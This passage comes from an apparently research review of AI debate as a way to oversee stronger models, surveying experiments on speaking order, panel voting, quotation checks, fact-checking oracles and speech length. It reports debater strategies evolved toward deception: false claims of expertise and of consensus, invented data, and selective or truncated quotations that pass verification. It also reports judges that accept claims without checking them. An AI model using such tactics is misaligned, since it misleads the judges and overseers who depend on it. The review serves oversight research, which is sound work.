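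Liu and colleagues found a more promising pattern among the 242 participants who explained their verdicts in answers the researchers could code. Those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, against 46% for the rest. This is a correlation, and much of it comes from the necklace story, where the marks in the carpet were the decisive clue and the figures were 85% and 25%. In a story about a missing quarterback, people who relied on physical evidence did worse than the others, at 63% against 76%. Relying on physical evidence did not protect people from the rhetoric either. In the altered debates, 69% of those who relied on it sided with the debater using the planted style.

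### Who speaks first

Speaking order appeared to have a larger effect than any of the four styles. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. In the plain debates, the figures were 75% and 32%.

But the true side always spoke first in the quarterback and necklace stories and always second in the other two, so the comparison could reflect the stories as much as the order. On the plain debates, the AI models were right in 5 of 12 verdicts for the first pair of stories and 8 of 12 for the second, which weakly suggests that the second pair was not simply harder. Running every story in both orders would have separated the effect of order from that of the stories.

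AI judges can favor the debater who speaks second. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku judged debates on moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance in all but one pairing. The second speaker could answer the first speaker's latest argument in every round and had the last word.

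A fixed turn limit does not remove an advantage that comes from speaking order, because it sets only the number of speeches. The usual remedy is to have both debaters write at the same time, then show the judge the speeches in both orders and average the verdicts. This is not possible when each speech replies to the one before, because swapping them would make the exchange incoherent.

### Debates without planted rhetoric

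A judge who is open to rhetoric may still learn something from a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, such as mirror life, then read a debate and chose again. Both debaters were Claude Opus 4.5, and they wrote simultaneously, each giving three speeches of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a consultancy instead of a debate, accuracy changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

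Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Nobody told these debaters to use empty rhetoric or measured how much of it they used. The experiment shows that people can gain from an ordinary debate with a word budget and a fixed number of turns, but it doesn't show what either rule contributed.

### When the judges are a panel

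In some systems called debates, several AI models each answer a question, read one another's answers, and vote again. No model has a side to defend, and the same models both try to persuade and decide. Such a panel can converge because its members copy the majority. This cannot happen in a debate before a single judge, because the judge sees no one else's vote and the debaters, who are rewarded for winning, have no reason to concede.

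*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) measured how much of a panel's agreement comes from the arguments. Seven AI models judged whether computer programs were correct, and a large set of tests established the true answers. Each model voted blind, then saw the other six verdicts, each with up to 400 characters of reasoning, and voted again. Across 291 programs, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, while the majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%.

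Shu then repeated the second vote under other conditions. In one, the other verdicts were random and came with stock sentences, for instance that the program "appears to have a logical error". The table compares the conditions on the 280 programs that had usable answers in every condition.

| What each model saw before the second vote | Unanimous after the vote | Share of the full rise |
|---|---|---|
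| Invented verdicts with stock reasons | 78% | 69% |
| No other verdicts, only a request to look again | 84% | 80% |
| The real verdicts without reasons | 90% | 92% |
| The real verdicts with reasons | 94% | 100% |

Before the second vote, 43% of the verdicts on these programs were unanimous, so invented verdicts with empty reasons reproduced about two thirds of the convergence (68% in a slightly larger set of 303 programs). Simply asking the models to look again produced even more convergence, so this result doesn't show that empty persuasion caused two thirds of it. Adding the real reasons to the real verdicts raised unanimity by only 4.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.1).

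Shu also reports that 89.5% of the changed votes in the invented condition moved towards the random majority on display. This mostly means that models changed from "incorrect" to "correct". Each invented verdict had an 82% chance of being "correct", to match the panel's real votes, so about 99% of the majorities on display would be for "correct". The figure isn't strong evidence of copying, because some models would probably have changed to "correct" on a second look anyway.

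The loss of disagreement matters because disagreement is a useful warning that the majority may be wrong. In the blind vote, the majority was wrong on 24 programs, and at least one model dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, the majority was wrong on 22 programs, and all 22 verdicts were unanimous. In one case, a model that had correctly found a bug dropped its objection because most of the other reviewers had approved the program.

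These figures probably understate the disagreement on hard questions. Shu had to drop more than half of the original 600 programs because at least one model gave an answer the software could not read, and this happened more often on contested programs.

Two of the findings still apply to a debate before one judge. First, an AI judge can change its verdict just from reconsidering it, so a before-and-after comparison needs a condition in which the judge reconsiders without a debate. Second, a debater can bring other people's verdicts into the debate by claiming that everyone agrees.

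### Sounding persuasive and arguing well

In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) built a debating platform called PERSUASIO to compare how persuasive debaters seem with how well their arguments hold up. Thirteen students and nine AI set-ups held 192 debates on government intervention in UK healthcare, immigration and welfare. The nine set-ups were three models, each run alone, as a team of cooperating agents, and as a team that could also look up arguments in a database.

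The platform labels each sentence as a move, such as making a claim, asking for a reason or conceding. A debater loses by conceding the opponent's original claim or withdrawing their own. If nobody has lost after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes when a person is taking part, the debate is a draw. The researchers made one ranking from these formal results and another, of perceived persuasiveness, from 9,702 judgements by people who compared short excerpts.

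The nine AI set-ups took the top nine places for perceived persuasiveness. In the formal ranking, a student came first, and students held five of the top ten places. GPT-4o with a team of agents and a database fell from first to thirteenth, and the same set-up with Grok-3 fell from second to fourteenth. Agreement between the two rankings was 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The formal ranking is seriously flawed as a measure of good argument. Each AI debater decided for itself whether it had conceded, so a stubborn model would rank above one that gave way easily, even if the second model's arguments were sound. Robinson and colleagues ran no significance tests, and the only topic was a political one with no correct answer to check either ranking against. Their results show that two measures of success in debate can produce different rankings, but not that the AI debaters won people over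 with empty rhetoric.

How rhetorical an argument sounds may also be a poor guide to how misleading it is. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI judges on answers to questions about images. The judges rejected 84% of the wrong answers when no explanation was given, but 77% when a persuasive explanation was attached. Across 41 persuasion techniques, how rhetorical the explanations sounded did not correlate with how much they misled the judges. These were single explanations with no opponent to answer them. If the same holds in debates, a rule against a showy tone could miss the most misleading speeches.

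### Strategies evolved to win

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) examines more directly what debaters do when only winning counts. The researchers kept the debating model fixed and evolved its instructions, using the hidden-text test with QuALITY stories. They started with 35 short instructions in seven families, including logic, authority, flattery and deception. After each tournament before an AI judge, they discarded the half of each family that had won least, and a model wrote new variants of the rest. They repeated this for 20 generations. As a control, they kept the worst instructions in one family instead of the best.

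The deception family began with five instructions, among them "You lie" and "You invent data". In the run that Reedi and colleagues print, both of these had disappeared by the fifth generation. By the twentieth, all five surviving instructions told the debater to pose as a leading authority on the topic, and most also told it to stress how widely others agreed. A judge can't learn what happens in a story from a claim of expertise, since either side can make one. In another run, the logic family led for most of the contest, and the deception family overtook it only in the last two generations.

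Speeches were limited to 150 words and debates to 600 throughout. These limits did not stop the appeals from developing, since a claim like "I am an expert" takes few words. The debaters' instructions did not require quotations.

The original deception instructions partly explain the outcome. Two of them already told the debater to exaggerate its qualifications and to claim falsely that everyone agreed, and the model writing the variants was told to stay within the same family of instructions. The researchers also evolved the instructions rather than the speeches, and did not count how often the speeches appealed to authority. The experiment shows that selection for winning can favour such appeals once they are available, but it does not measure how often a debater trained from scratch would come up with them.

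In a run with a small model and ten questions, strategies that won more debates also led the judge to the right answer more often, with a correlation of 0.89. That figure includes the family of deliberately bad strategies, which probably makes the relationship look stronger than it would be among competent debaters.

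## Experiments on verified quotations and checked facts

Reedi's debaters did not have to quote the story, so they could win with claims about their own expertise. Other researchers have restricted debaters to evidence that the judge knows is genuine, or have given the judge a way to check what the debaters say. In the earliest of these experiments, the debaters could not use words.

### Debates made only of true evidence

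Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Two debaters could see the whole image, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed. One debater named the correct digit and the other a wrong one. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time, four or six in total. A debater could choose a misleading pixel but could not change its value. The debater whose digit the judge rated more likely won.

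The researchers trained the judge beforehand to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels and left it unchanged during the debates. The debaters were search programs that tried thousands of continuations before each move.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest debater wins if the liar must commit to one digit | Honest debater wins if the liar need not commit |
|---|---|---|---|
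| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

Choosing between two digits was not necessarily easier than picking one of ten, because the honest debater had to win nine separate games, one against each wrong digit. In the last column, the liar did not name a digit in advance and won if the judge chose any wrong one.

With four pixels, debate improved on random pixels by 37 points when the liar had to commit to a claim, but by less than 12 points otherwise. An honest debater who knows the lie can reveal the pixels that fit it worst, but an uncommitted liar can change its claim after every move. The pixels were real in both versions, so much of the improvement came from requiring commitment.

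The lies that still worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Passing off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9, was particularly easy. Most of a 5 overlaps with an 8, so to refute the lie, the honest debater needed to show a blank spot where an 8 would have a stroke. The rules did not allow this, because debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the writing. Quotations have the same weakness, because a debater has no line to quote to prove that an event never happens in a story.

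Irving's team also built a version for people, in which two debaters argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. They can say anything, but each may reveal only one pixel. Suppose Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, and Bob says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that a blade of grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. The argument narrows until they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice reveals. If Alice had lied about a colour, Bob could have exposed the lie with his own pixel, so if he doesn't use it, he effectively accepts her claim. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie, but they played the game only informally. Their experience suggests that a single check can do much to prevent lying if a knowledgeable opponent decides where to use it.

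### The pixel game with a consultant

The 2018 experiment compared debate with random pixels, but not with a single agent choosing all the evidence. A later team added this comparison, using images of digits and clothing, and photographs of animals and vehicles. They divided each image into 36 cells and showed the judge four. They also made a harder version of each image set by removing simple statistical differences between the classes. In consultancy, one agent named a class and chose all four cells, while in debate an opponent chose two of them.

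When the judge was trained only on random cells, a more capable consultant made its answers less accurate. With the consultant at full strength, the judge named the correct class 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points less often than with random cells. Every cell the consultant showed was real, but it had learned to find the rare combinations that fooled the judge. Accuracy with debate stayed roughly level as the agents grew stronger, and at full strength it was 4.8 to 22.9 points higher than with consultancy. But it was never more than 2.9 points higher than with random cells, so the opponent mostly prevented the harm done by selection and added little beyond that.

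The researchers then trained judges on the cells that the agents actually chose, and debate lost its advantage. When the judge could also see which class the first agent had named, accuracy on the digits was 94.4% in consultancy, 93.3% to 94.1% in debates with two turns, and 88% to 89% in debates with four. The researchers had no clear explanation for the drop with four turns. A judge who has learned that the evidence is hand-picked can allow for the selection, much as Glazer and Rubinstein's listener did by raising the pass mark.

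Judges who saw only the cells, and not the named classes, did better when they knew who had revealed each cell. In one version with four turns, their accuracy was 85.2% with this information and 73.7% when the researchers mixed the cells up. In another version, both debaters could name the same class, and they often did. Neither then had a reason to reveal anything useful, and the judge's accuracy fell to about 58%, slightly below its accuracy with random cells.

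These results may not carry over to text. A judge can usually learn something from four random cells of a digit, but four random lines from a novel would rarely answer a question about the plot. The pixel games also leave out the argument that normally accompanies evidence.

### Quotations in debates between language models

Khan and colleagues ran the main test to date of debate with verified quotations, using the hidden-text design. Their debaters wrote simultaneously for three rounds. In the main comparison, each debater was a copy of GPT-4-Turbo that drafted 16 versions of every speech and submitted the one a scoring model rated most persuasive. The questions came from the hard part of QuALITY, and every reader given unlimited time had answered them correctly.

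The researchers recruited 30 judges for the human experiment and kept 21, based on their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations. They did not select for correct answers, because a real overseer would have no answer key. The judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions and received no feedback during the test.

Human judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, and AI judges were right 48% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Reading a debate raised these figures to the 88% and 76% reported earlier, well above the results for consultancy. An AI judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed a little over 60% of the gap between guessing and reading the story for AI judges.

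The researchers also varied how persuasive the debaters were by using different models and different numbers of drafts. AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the debaters improved more at defending correct answers than wrong ones. More persuasive consultants, however, made judges less accurate. These results are encouraging for debate, but the quotation check was in force throughout, and the pattern might have been different if debaters could invent evidence.

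Of the 16 human judges who filled in a questionnaire partway through the project, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations when deciding.

### How the check works

The quotation tool is a short piece of software that follows a fixed procedure:

1. The debater's instructions say to put direct quotations from the story between a pair of tags.
2. The software removes punctuation and capital letters from both the quotation and the story.
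3. It searches the story for the same run of words.
4. If it finds them, it replaces the tags with a pair that marks the quotation as verified. If not, the new tags mark it as unverified.
5. The judge, whose instructions are to trust only verified quotations, sees the marks along with the speech. The debaters see them in later rounds.

The software leaves quotations without the tags unchanged. The instructions also tell debaters to point out when an opponent offers no direct quotations.

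The match is strict, so changing one word makes an otherwise accurate quotation fail. This does not seem to have hurt honest debaters much. The researchers did not list unverified quotations by the honest side as a cause in any of the debates that human judges got wrong.

The check also affected which speeches the judge saw. The software marked all 16 drafts before the scoring model chose among them, so that model could favour drafts with verified quotations. Debaters that picked from several drafts used more verified quotations on average. GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest debater, invented fewer quotations than the Claude models or GPT-3.5-Turbo. Khan's team thought GPT-4-Turbo's use of genuine quotations was probably one reason it won so often, but a stronger model may also win for many other reasons.

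The software checks only that the quoted words are in the story. In one debate about how a narrator regards a man called Gorb, a draft speech quoted the line "Good-by, Mr. Gorb" as evidence of a complete lack of faith in him. The software can confirm the quotation but not this interpretation. It also does not check who spoke a line, or whether the speaker was lying or joking.

Even the wording of a verified quotation can mislead. From the sentence "I never believed that she took the money", a debater could quote "she took the money" and have it marked as verified. Because the software ignores punctuation, a debater could also turn a character's question, "You killed him?", into the statement "You killed him." A stricter match would detect the changed punctuation, but not the omission of "I never believed that".

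### Quotations only, arguments only, or both

Khan and colleagues ran an ablation to measure the value of the quotation system. In its three conditions, debaters could present only quotations, argue without the quotation system, or do both as usual. GPT-4-Turbo served as the debaters and the judge, and the researchers repeated the comparison for consultancy.

In both debate and consultancy, the judge was most accurate with quotations only, less accurate with the usual combination of quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments only. The researchers describe accuracy with quotations alone as much higher than with the combination.

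The theory of unverifiable claims would predict the poor result for arguments alone. If a dishonest debater invents an event, the honest debater's objection is just another claim the judge cannot check.

Surprisingly, adding arguments to quotations made the judge less accurate. Arguments let the honest debater explain why a quotation matters, but they also let the dishonest debater explain it away or use a genuine quotation to support a false account. The dishonest debater gained more. This is some of the most direct evidence that an AI judge can do better when debaters have less freedom to persuade.

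If the usual word limit applied, debaters who could only quote had room to show the judge more of the story. Part of the improvement may then have come from the extra evidence rather than from the absence of persuasive prose.

The ablation also removed quotations and their verification together. It had no condition in which debaters could quote freely while the judge saw no verification marks, so we know that verified quotations were better than none for this judge, but not how much the verification contributed.

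The researchers also did not run the three conditions with human judges. They kept both quotations and arguments in the main experiment because that was more natural for people to read. A line from a story usually makes sense on its own, but a judge may not understand a line from a mathematical proof or a computer program without an explanation. Quotations also matter less if the judge can see the source. Elasky and Nakasako, summarizing earlier work, observe that debate has an advantage when the judge must rely on what debaters quote, but not when the judge can read everything.

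### When genuine quotations are not enough

Human judges still chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates. To find out why, Khan's team read the transcripts, the judges' explanations and the relevant parts of the stories. The team could list several causes for one mistake, so the percentages for each cause overlap.

| Problem | Share of wrong debate verdicts |
|---|---|
| The correct debater used evidence poorly | 67% |
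| The correct debater did not answer the opponent adequately | 26% |
| The correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations | 26% |
| The correct answer required large inferences beyond the text | 14% |

In the most common case, the correct debater failed to use a line from the story that clearly supported the right answer or disproved something the opponent had said. Checking quotations cannot fix this, because the software only examines the lines that debaters quote. The researchers concluded that the debaters' skill limited accuracy more than the judges' skill did.

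In about a quarter of the mistakes, the debater had no ideal line to quote. For example, a character's motive may emerge gradually over a story without anyone stating it. If the wrong answer matches one striking sentence, a rule that makes quotations the only trustworthy evidence favours the wrong side.

The researchers examined only the debates that judges got wrong, and they knew the correct answers when they did so. Debaters may also have quoted poorly in many debates that judges got right, so we can't tell from the 67% how much accuracy would have improved with better quotations.

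AI judges also sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified. The researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to reduce this. The software could prevent it by deleting unverified quotations before the judge reads the speech, but that would also delete accurate quotations with small copying errors.

The basic limit of string matching is that it cannot detect selective quotation. Suppose the question is whether a captain trusts the ship's engineer, and the story contains nine lines that show distrust and one early compliment. A debater who quotes only the compliment gets the same verified mark as one who quotes a line that shows distrust. To detect the difference, the software would have to understand the story well enough to identify a fair selection, and then it could answer the question itself. The opponent is supposed to supply the other nine lines, but the most common cause of error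 in these debates was that the debater arguing for the correct answer failed to use the best evidence.

Verification becomes less reliable when debaters can cite any published work instead of one known text. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tested an automated check on references written by AI models. The check agreed with human labels on only 46% of a sample. It could not distinguish an invented reference from a real one that its sources did not cover, or judge whether a real work supported the claim attached to it. The researchers therefore had a language model with web search re-examine the 31,980 references that the first check had called fabricated or unverifiable. They accepted the first check's confirmed references without re-examining them, a shortcut that had worked on earlier data but failed on this set.

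### Letting the judge check a few facts

Another approach is to let the judge ask whether particular claims are true. In April 2026, a researcher tested this with page-length descriptions of three fictional continents, written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researcher prepared 106 questions, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. The questions required the debaters to combine several facts, for example to decide whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened one country's economy relative to its rival's.

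Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description and debated for three rounds. The judge was either another copy of the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, and it saw only the debate. It could then submit a limited number of the debaters' claims to an "oracle", another copy of the larger model that could read the description. The oracle was supposed to answer "yes" if the description supported the claim, "no" if it contradicted the claim, and "not addressed" otherwise.

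The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

| Claims the judge could check | Larger judge (70B) | Smaller judge (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

Each figure comes from 318 debates, three per question, except the one for 20 checks, which comes from only 39. With one to five checks, both judges made more mistakes than with none. The larger judge's mistakes rose from 6 to 30 when it could check two claims. The smaller judge's increases with one and five checks are small enough that they could be due to chance.

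The researcher then read the debates that a judge had got right without checks and wrong with them. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, it had checked a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater, and the oracle had rejected the claim. In one debate, the judge checked whether a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description stated that the government had paid and did not mention a dispute. The oracle should have answered "not addressed" but answered "no", which made the honest debater appear to be lying.

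The smaller judge usually failed in a different way. In about 80% of its cases, it asked the oracle to check a statement by the dishonest debater that was true but irrelevant. When the oracle confirmed the statement, the judge took this as a sign that the debater's whole argument was better. A dishonest debater can easily find such statements, so confirming one should hardly affect which debater the judge believes.

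A careful judge would also allow for errors by the oracle. Suppose a judge is 98% sure of answer A (odds of 49:1) and asks the oracle about a claim that must be true if A is correct and false if B is. The oracle rejects nine in ten false claims, but also one in ten true ones. A "no" is then nine times as likely if B is correct, so the odds on A fall to 49:9, or about 84%. The judge should be less confident but still choose A, whereas a judge who treated the oracle as infallible would switch to B.

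The researcher was cautious about generalizing from the experiment to debate as a whole. The oracle's mistakes may be a flaw that a better experimental design could remove, and the larger judge was already less easily impressed by irrelevant facts. Both models were fairly weak by the standards of 2026. But people also misread fact-checks and put too much trust in speakers who get minor details right, so the researcher did not expect these problems to disappear with more capable judges.

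The larger judge was also 98% accurate without any checks, which left almost no room for improvement. That is unexpected, since the judge knew nothing about the continents and a dishonest debater could have made up facts. In the published sample debate, the dishonest debater didn't do this. It accepted that the blockaded country's iron output had overtaken its earlier bronze output, but argued that this was misleading because of the costs involved. If most of the dishonest debaters behaved like this, there were few lies for a factual check to catch. Debaters trained to win might make up more facts, which might make checking more useful.

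The judge also chose which claims to check, although it knew less than anyone else in the debate. In the cat-and-dog game and in the formal models of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a debater chooses the disputed point because it knows where its opponent is wrong. An opponent would have no reason to use a check on a true but irrelevant fact. The experiment did not test letting the debaters choose what the oracle checked.

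### Checking and appearing to check

A judge can also fail to verify a claim despite having everything needed to do so. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined the reasons AI judges gave for their verdicts when one model proposed a solution and a critic could attack it. Some of the tasks were ARC puzzles, which require working out a rule from example grids and applying it to a new grid. In 89% to 100% of the cases where a judge accepted a wrong solution to a puzzle, it had adopted the proposer's rule and gone through the proposer's worked examples but had not tested the rule on the new grid.

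On programming problems, the judge took shortcuts in 92% to 100% of such cases in two of the three model pairings, most often by restating the other model's claims as if that verified them. In the weakest pairing, reviewers also attributed 30% to 75% of the correct rejections to luck, because the judge had not done the work needed to justify them. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which summarises the research, advises anyone who wants to use debate for training to find out first whether the judge verifies criticism or simply treats it as testimony.

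*DS@GT ARC at Touché* describes a related problem in debates where models retrieve supporting documents.

In *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026), the AI judges largely agreed with one another, but their agreement predicted the official labels least reliably on quality, which includes whether the evidence supports the response. Several judges can find the same response convincing without any of them establishing that its sources support it.

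Access to sources can also strengthen people's mistaken beliefs. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), participants assessed an AI system's answers and could do research online. They became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. No opposing debater pointed them towards contrary evidence, so the result applies more directly to consultancy than to debate.

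### The missing comparison

No debate experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have kept the quotations and removed only their verification. The closest ablations varied other features. *Tool-MAD* (2026) compared debating agents with and without search tools on fact-checking questions. Agents with tools were consistently more accurate, and the best results came from pairing an agent that retrieved documents with one that searched the web. This shows that debaters benefit from finding evidence, but it doesn't show whether verifying that evidence helps judges. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) reused a tool for verifying quotations, but its ablations varied features such as the number of turns and the judge's prompt.

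Researchers could easily run part of the missing test by showing judges the same speeches with and without the verification marks and comparing the verdicts. That would measure how much the marks help a judge, but not how they affect the debaters, who may invent fewer quotations when told that software will check them. To measure that effect too, researchers would need to tell some debaters that nobody will check their quotations and have them write new speeches.

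## Experiments that vary speech length and the number of turns

Length and turn limits are the easiest rules to enforce because software can count words and turns in any debate, whereas it can check a quotation only if it has the source. Khan and colleagues varied both speech length and the number of rounds, and other researchers have since tested how stopping a debate before the rebuttals affects the judge.

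### Longer speeches won more often

In one attempt to improve their debaters, Khan's team had a second model criticise a draft speech and the debater rewrite it. The rewritten speeches won more often, but they were also much longer, so the researchers could not tell whether the arguments had improved or the judge preferred longer speeches.

The researchers ran a tournament among six debaters, with Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo each entered at speech lengths of 100, 200 and 300 words. The debaters argued over 291 QuALITY questions before a GPT-4-Turbo judge. In every match, each debater defended both the right and the wrong answers, so neither gained from having the easier side. The researchers summarised the results as Elo ratings, in which a 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of the time. Ratings rose noticeably with speech length.

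The tournament alone doesn't establish the Khan team's conclusion that AI judges favour longer arguments even when they are worse. A 300-word speech has room for more quotations from the story and more replies to the opponent, and a judge who can't see the story has good reason to be influenced by both. The researchers did not compare speeches with the same content at different lengths or report how often the judge was right at each length. The tournament does show that a debater allowed to write more than its opponent has an advantage, which is reason enough to hold both sides to the same length.

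### How the cap worked

Debaters did not always keep to the length requested in the prompt, and Claude sometimes wrote 70 words too many. When the model that criticised drafts gave five pieces of feedback, debaters tried to address them all and exceeded the word limit, so the researchers reduced the feedback to two points.

The target length was 100 words, and software rejected any draft shorter than 70 words or longer than 150. It requested three drafts for every one it needed, so a debater that chose the most persuasive of 16 drafts started with 48. If too few passed, the software used rejected drafts to make up the number, cutting overlong ones to the limit and adding a marker to show the cut. When the cut fell inside a quotation, the software closed the quotation tag so that it could still check the words before the cut. This could occasionally produce a misleading quotation. For example,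 if a story said "He was loyal to the captain until the mutiny" and the cut came after "captain", the shortened quotation would still pass as verified.

The cap also allowed opponents' speeches to differ in length, since 150 words is more than twice 70. But GPT-4-Turbo's speeches stayed close to the 100-word target, so the differences in the main experiment were probably small. Claude's and GPT-3.5-Turbo's speeches varied more.

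The cap also limited debates and consultancies to the same total of 900 words over three rounds, so debate could not win by giving the judge more to read. Khan's team first matched the lengths for human judges to rule out this explanation. Debate still did better in that trial, which had 16 questions and 318 verdicts.

### Short and long speeches before human judges

The week before that trial, the team had human judges decide debates with speeches of either 80 to 110 words or 300 to 350 words. The judges gave 578 verdicts on 32 questions. Both sides of a debate wrote at the same length, unlike in the tournament, so the experiment tested whether judges do better with more or less text, rather than whether one side can win by writing more.

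The paper shows the accuracies only in a chart and does not discuss the difference between the two lengths. Across the team's human experiments with GPT-4 debaters, which also differed in prompts and questions, accuracy stayed between 86% and 92% in debates where the judge asked no questions. Human judges evidently coped with a wide range of speech lengths. But the comparison of the two lengths could easily have missed a modest effect. If the verdicts were split evenly among short debates, long debates, short consultancies and long consultancies, each group had about 145, and chance alone could produce a gap of seven percentage points between short and long debates.

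Of the judges who filled in the team's questionnaire shortly before this test, 56% said that longer speeches were easier to judge, and 38% saw no difference. The team had not yet enforced word limits, so the judges were thinking of speeches that happened to differ in length. A speech can also be easy to judge because it sounds clear and complete, even if it is wrong. Still, the answers give some reason to doubt that people want the shortest possible debate.

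A tight cap on speech length removes evidence and explanation if debaters already use their space well. Khan's debaters often did not. They repeated quotations and missed evidence, which suggests that they had more trouble choosing evidence than fitting it in. The team's test of quotations without arguments also suggests that commentary was less useful than quotations, at least to an AI judge. A cap could therefore count only a debater's own words and exempt verified quotations, although a debater could then overwhelm the judge with genuine but irrelevant ones. None of these experiments tried such a cap.

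### Do current AI judges still prefer length?

GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023, so the tournament's results may not apply well to current judges. More recent measurements conflict, partly because researchers separate length from content in different ways, and some do not separate them at all.

The largest effect comes from a comparison that did not control length. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four AI judges compared summaries of 200 articles, and the longer summary won about 74% of the pairs in which the judge reached a decision. The winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. But a longer summary may cover more of the article, so the preference for it may have been justified.

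*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier work that attributed most of the success of longer answers to the amount of information they contain, and the rest to other qualities. It also cites evidence that GPT-4 systematically preferred long answers even when they were wrong. The same judge could show both patterns.

*AudioJudge* (2025) controlled for quality by comparing pairs of spoken answers with equal ratings. Every audio model tested as a judge preferred the longer answer significantly more often. This preference hardly changed the overall ranking of the systems that produced the answers, because only about a fifth of all pairs had equal ratings. Two skilled debaters may be more evenly matched than most pairs of chatbot answers, so a small preference for length could matter more in debate.

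At the other extreme, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured 21 AI judges on a standard set of chatbot conversations and found almost no verbosity bias. The highest score was 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini, and 17 judges scored below 0.005. The researchers used one set of instructions and one measure of length differences, and they cautioned that the result may not hold for other tasks.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) reports a more informative test, in which five AI judges compared pairs of answers. In some pairs, the researchers had padded the longer answer with filler, and in others they had cut off the shorter answer, leaving it incomplete. When one answer was incomplete, all five judges rated the complete one as better in 88% to 100% of pairs. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o marked down filler, while other judges favoured the longer answer whatever it contained.

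A judge can also lean too far towards brevity. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models, which score answers to train another model. The researchers had a model rewrite solutions to school mathematics problems at two to three times the length while keeping the same answer. They measured how often each reward model preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one.

| Reward model | Accuracy when the correct solution is concise | Accuracy when the correct solution is verbose |
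|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

Only DeBERTa, the oldest of these models, did better when the correct solution was long. The other four did better when it was short, by 7.5 to 25 percentage points. A correction meant to cancel the influence of length lowered DeBERTa's accuracy on verbose correct solutions from 83.7% to 46.6%, so most of its apparent skill had been a preference for length. It raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy from 56.2% to 75.5%.

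The effect of a word cap therefore depends on the judge. A cap protects a judge who rewards filler. It does little for a judge who already penalizes filler but values complete answers, and it may cut some of the explanation. If the judge prefers brevity, a debater could win by leaving things out, and a minimum length like Khan's 70 words becomes more useful than the cap. A sensible first step is to show the judge padded and shortened versions of the same speeches and see how the verdicts change. The measurements above come from judges comparing single answers, so they don't show how much length influences a current judge when an opponent can point out the padding.

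### Extra rounds before an AI judge

Khan's team also varied the number of rounds. GPT-4-Turbo debaters and consultants, each choosing from 16 drafts, argued for up to six rounds on a set of 400 questions. In debate, AI judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. With more rounds, accuracy fell significantly for weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo and stayed about the same for GPT-4-Turbo.

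Replies are supposed to be the main advantage of debate, and they begin in the second round, because in the first neither debater has seen the other's speech. If a judge does best after one round, the replies have given that judge no net benefit.

The researchers offered two explanations. Weaker judges could not weigh a growing set of arguments, and the debater with the wrong answer seemed to become more persuasive as the debate went on. The researchers linked this growing persuasiveness to the honest debater's poor choice of quotations and expected the decline to shrink if that debater found better ones. This is plausible, because a debater who uses a good quotation in round one may have only a weaker one or a repeat left for round four, while the opponent has had time to explain the good one away.

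In another of the team's analyses, however, the model that scored draft speeches, also GPT-4-Turbo, rated the wrong side's drafts less convincing in later rounds and the right side's more convincing. Its input differed slightly from the judge's, with a stock sentence in place of the opponent's newest speech. Still, the analysis suggests that the decline may be due more to the limits of weaker judges than to any improvement in the wrong side's case.

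Consultancy became more accurate with extra rounds. Consultants became less persuasive over time whichever answer they defended, and Khan's team suggested that the AI judge became less inclined to agree with them as it asked more questions. This makes the comparison with debate uneven, because each extra round of consultancy included another question from the judge, whereas extra debate rounds added only speeches.

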